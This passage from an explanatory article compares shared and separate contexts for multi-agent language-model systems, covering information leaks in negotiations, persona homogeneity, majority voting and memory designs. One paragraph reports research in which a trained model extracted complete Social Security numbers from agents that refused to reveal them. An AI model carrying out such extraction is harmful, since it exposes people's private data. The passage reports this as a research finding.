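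However, this ability can depend on the prompt's format. The open model Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points for unheard speech when only the layout of the scene's data changed. Four changes together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21. When Zhang instead removed the inaccessible content and left what the character could observe, such as someone putting an object away, net use in the open models fell from 61 points to zero, and the characters still used information they were allowed to have.

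### A buyer and a seller

Suppose a buyer will pay at most 100 for a used bicycle and a seller will accept no less than 80. Each keeps their limit secret from the other, and both would accept any price between 80 and 100.

In one context, the prompt contains both numbers. The model might have the buyer open at 80 and the seller ask for 100, then have them agree on 90. In two contexts, the buyer might open at 55 and the seller at 130, and also reach 90 after eight messages. The final price doesn't reveal the leak, but the opening offers do, because a buyer who has never seen the number 80 has no reason to start there.

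The leaked information can also affect how much each side concedes later and whether it walks away. A buyer who knows the seller's floor can safely refuse 95, but a real buyer doesn't know it and has to consider that the seller may leave. If the floor were 110, no deal would be possible, and an author who knows both sides' limits could end the talks after one exchange.

Zhang's twin scenes suggest a way to measure this. An experimenter runs the negotiation many times with a floor of 80 and many times with a floor of 60, keeps everything else the same, and has the buyer speak first:

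leak = (average first offer with floor 80 − average first offer with floor 60) / (80 − 60)

If the averages in one context are 79 and 62, the leak is 17 / 20 = 0.85, so the buyer's average offer shifts by 85% of the change in a number the buyer shouldn't know. With two contexts, the buyer's input is identical in both versions, so any difference is due to chance. Swapping the roles and varying the buyer's limit tests the seller in the same way. The experimenter should also compare the full range of offers, because opposite effects could leave the average unchanged.

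After the first offer, a good buyer should use what the seller says to estimate the floor. To distinguish this inference from a leak, the experimenter can fix a conversation that fits both floors, for example one in which the seller has asked for 130 and then 115, and change only the secret floor before the buyer's next offer. The experimenter could also have the seller state the floor openly, to check that the buyer still uses what it is allowed to know.

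*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline in which private information can't leak through a shared prompt. The researchers ran 160 negotiations between agents in separate contexts, each over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer. Each agent had a private table that gave points for every outcome, up to a total of 100. The researchers then asked each agent what it thought the other side wanted. The agents' estimates of the lowest score the other side would accept were wrong by 23 points on average. If a buyer in a shared context is far more accurate than that, it is probably reading the seller's private information in the prompt.

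These agents agreed in 96% of cases, although all their information was private. So the 30% that Zhou and colleagues measured is not a general limit for separate contexts. Every scenario in the newer study allowed a deal that both sides would accept, which makes agreement easier. But the deals were often poor. Both sides wanted the same thing on one of the five issues, yet 77% of the deals missed the best outcome for both.

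Separate contexts prevent a buyer from reading the seller's lowest acceptable price in the prompt, but the seller can still leak it when answering clever questions. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that harmless replies carry some information about a secret in the context even when the model refuses to reveal it. It also reports that a model trained to exploit this leakage extracted complete Social Security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

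### Separate contexts, similar voices

Users often set up a panel of experts to get independent opinions. Separate contexts prevent the fifth expert from copying the first four, but all five still come from the same weights.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, politics and hobbies, and had each persona fill in a personality questionnaire. They compared the answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States. The share of people whose answers were similar to those of at least one persona ranged from 80% for the best model to 6% for the worst.

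In most of the models, the personas clustered into a few exaggerated types. With Qwen3-32B, personas meant to be high in a trait differed from those meant to be low in it by an average of 13.7 standard deviations, while a difference of 2 counts as huge among people. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 hardly helped, and further training on role-play made the answers less varied in both models that the researchers could compare before and after. They tested no general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the newest chatbots may do better.

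*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that run independently and choose among fixed reactions to a situation. The agents converged most strongly when one option looked like the correct one, but they also converged on matters of taste such as food preferences, where 96% gave the most common answer.

This limits what a vote among the experts can achieve. If five experts are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. If all five always give the same answer, the majority is still right only 60% of the time, and four of them add only computation. Using different models might make the errors more independent. But in a small trial in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, a mixture of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku was at most half a point better than the best single-model workflow,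 and on some benchmarks it was worse.

### Which tasks suit which design

One shared context suits work in which every role may see all the information and the turns are short, such as drafting and reviewing a page of code. The reviewer can read the exact wording of the task and the programmer's reasons directly, instead of relying on a summary that might omit them. One context also suits a novelist who wants a well-shaped scene between the siblings, because the author should know that Mara will be found out and can prepare for it in Tobias's first line.

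A separate context for each role is better when private knowledge affects the outcome, as in a negotiation, a detective game or a simulation of how a rumour spreads. A strong model may be able to keep each role's secrets from the others in one shared context, but the experimenter would have to retest this after every change to the prompt.

Long work that divides into independent parts also favours several contexts, because each part produces text the others don't need. *E-mem* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) splits a long history of conversations into segments and gives each to a small model. A search step picks the relevant segments, their models extract evidence with dates, and a central model combines it. On a test of long conversations, this system scored almost 8 points higher than the best earlier memory system and used over 70% fewer tokens. The comparison was with other memory systems,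 so it doesn't show how a single large context would have performed.

Separate contexts can also run one after another. In *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026), an agent builds engineering simulations step by step, and after each step the software replaces the agent's context with a short record of the finished work. A separate agent searches the manuals, so the pages it reads never enter the main context. The system completed 16 of 18 runs, but *MarkovSim* doesn't compare it with one continuous context.

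For a long story with secrets, the software can keep one complete record of events and build a separate context from it whenever a character speaks. The software then has to note who was present at every conversation. If the record wrongly places Tobias in the kitchen when Mara mentions the developer, he will know her secret even though he has a separate context.
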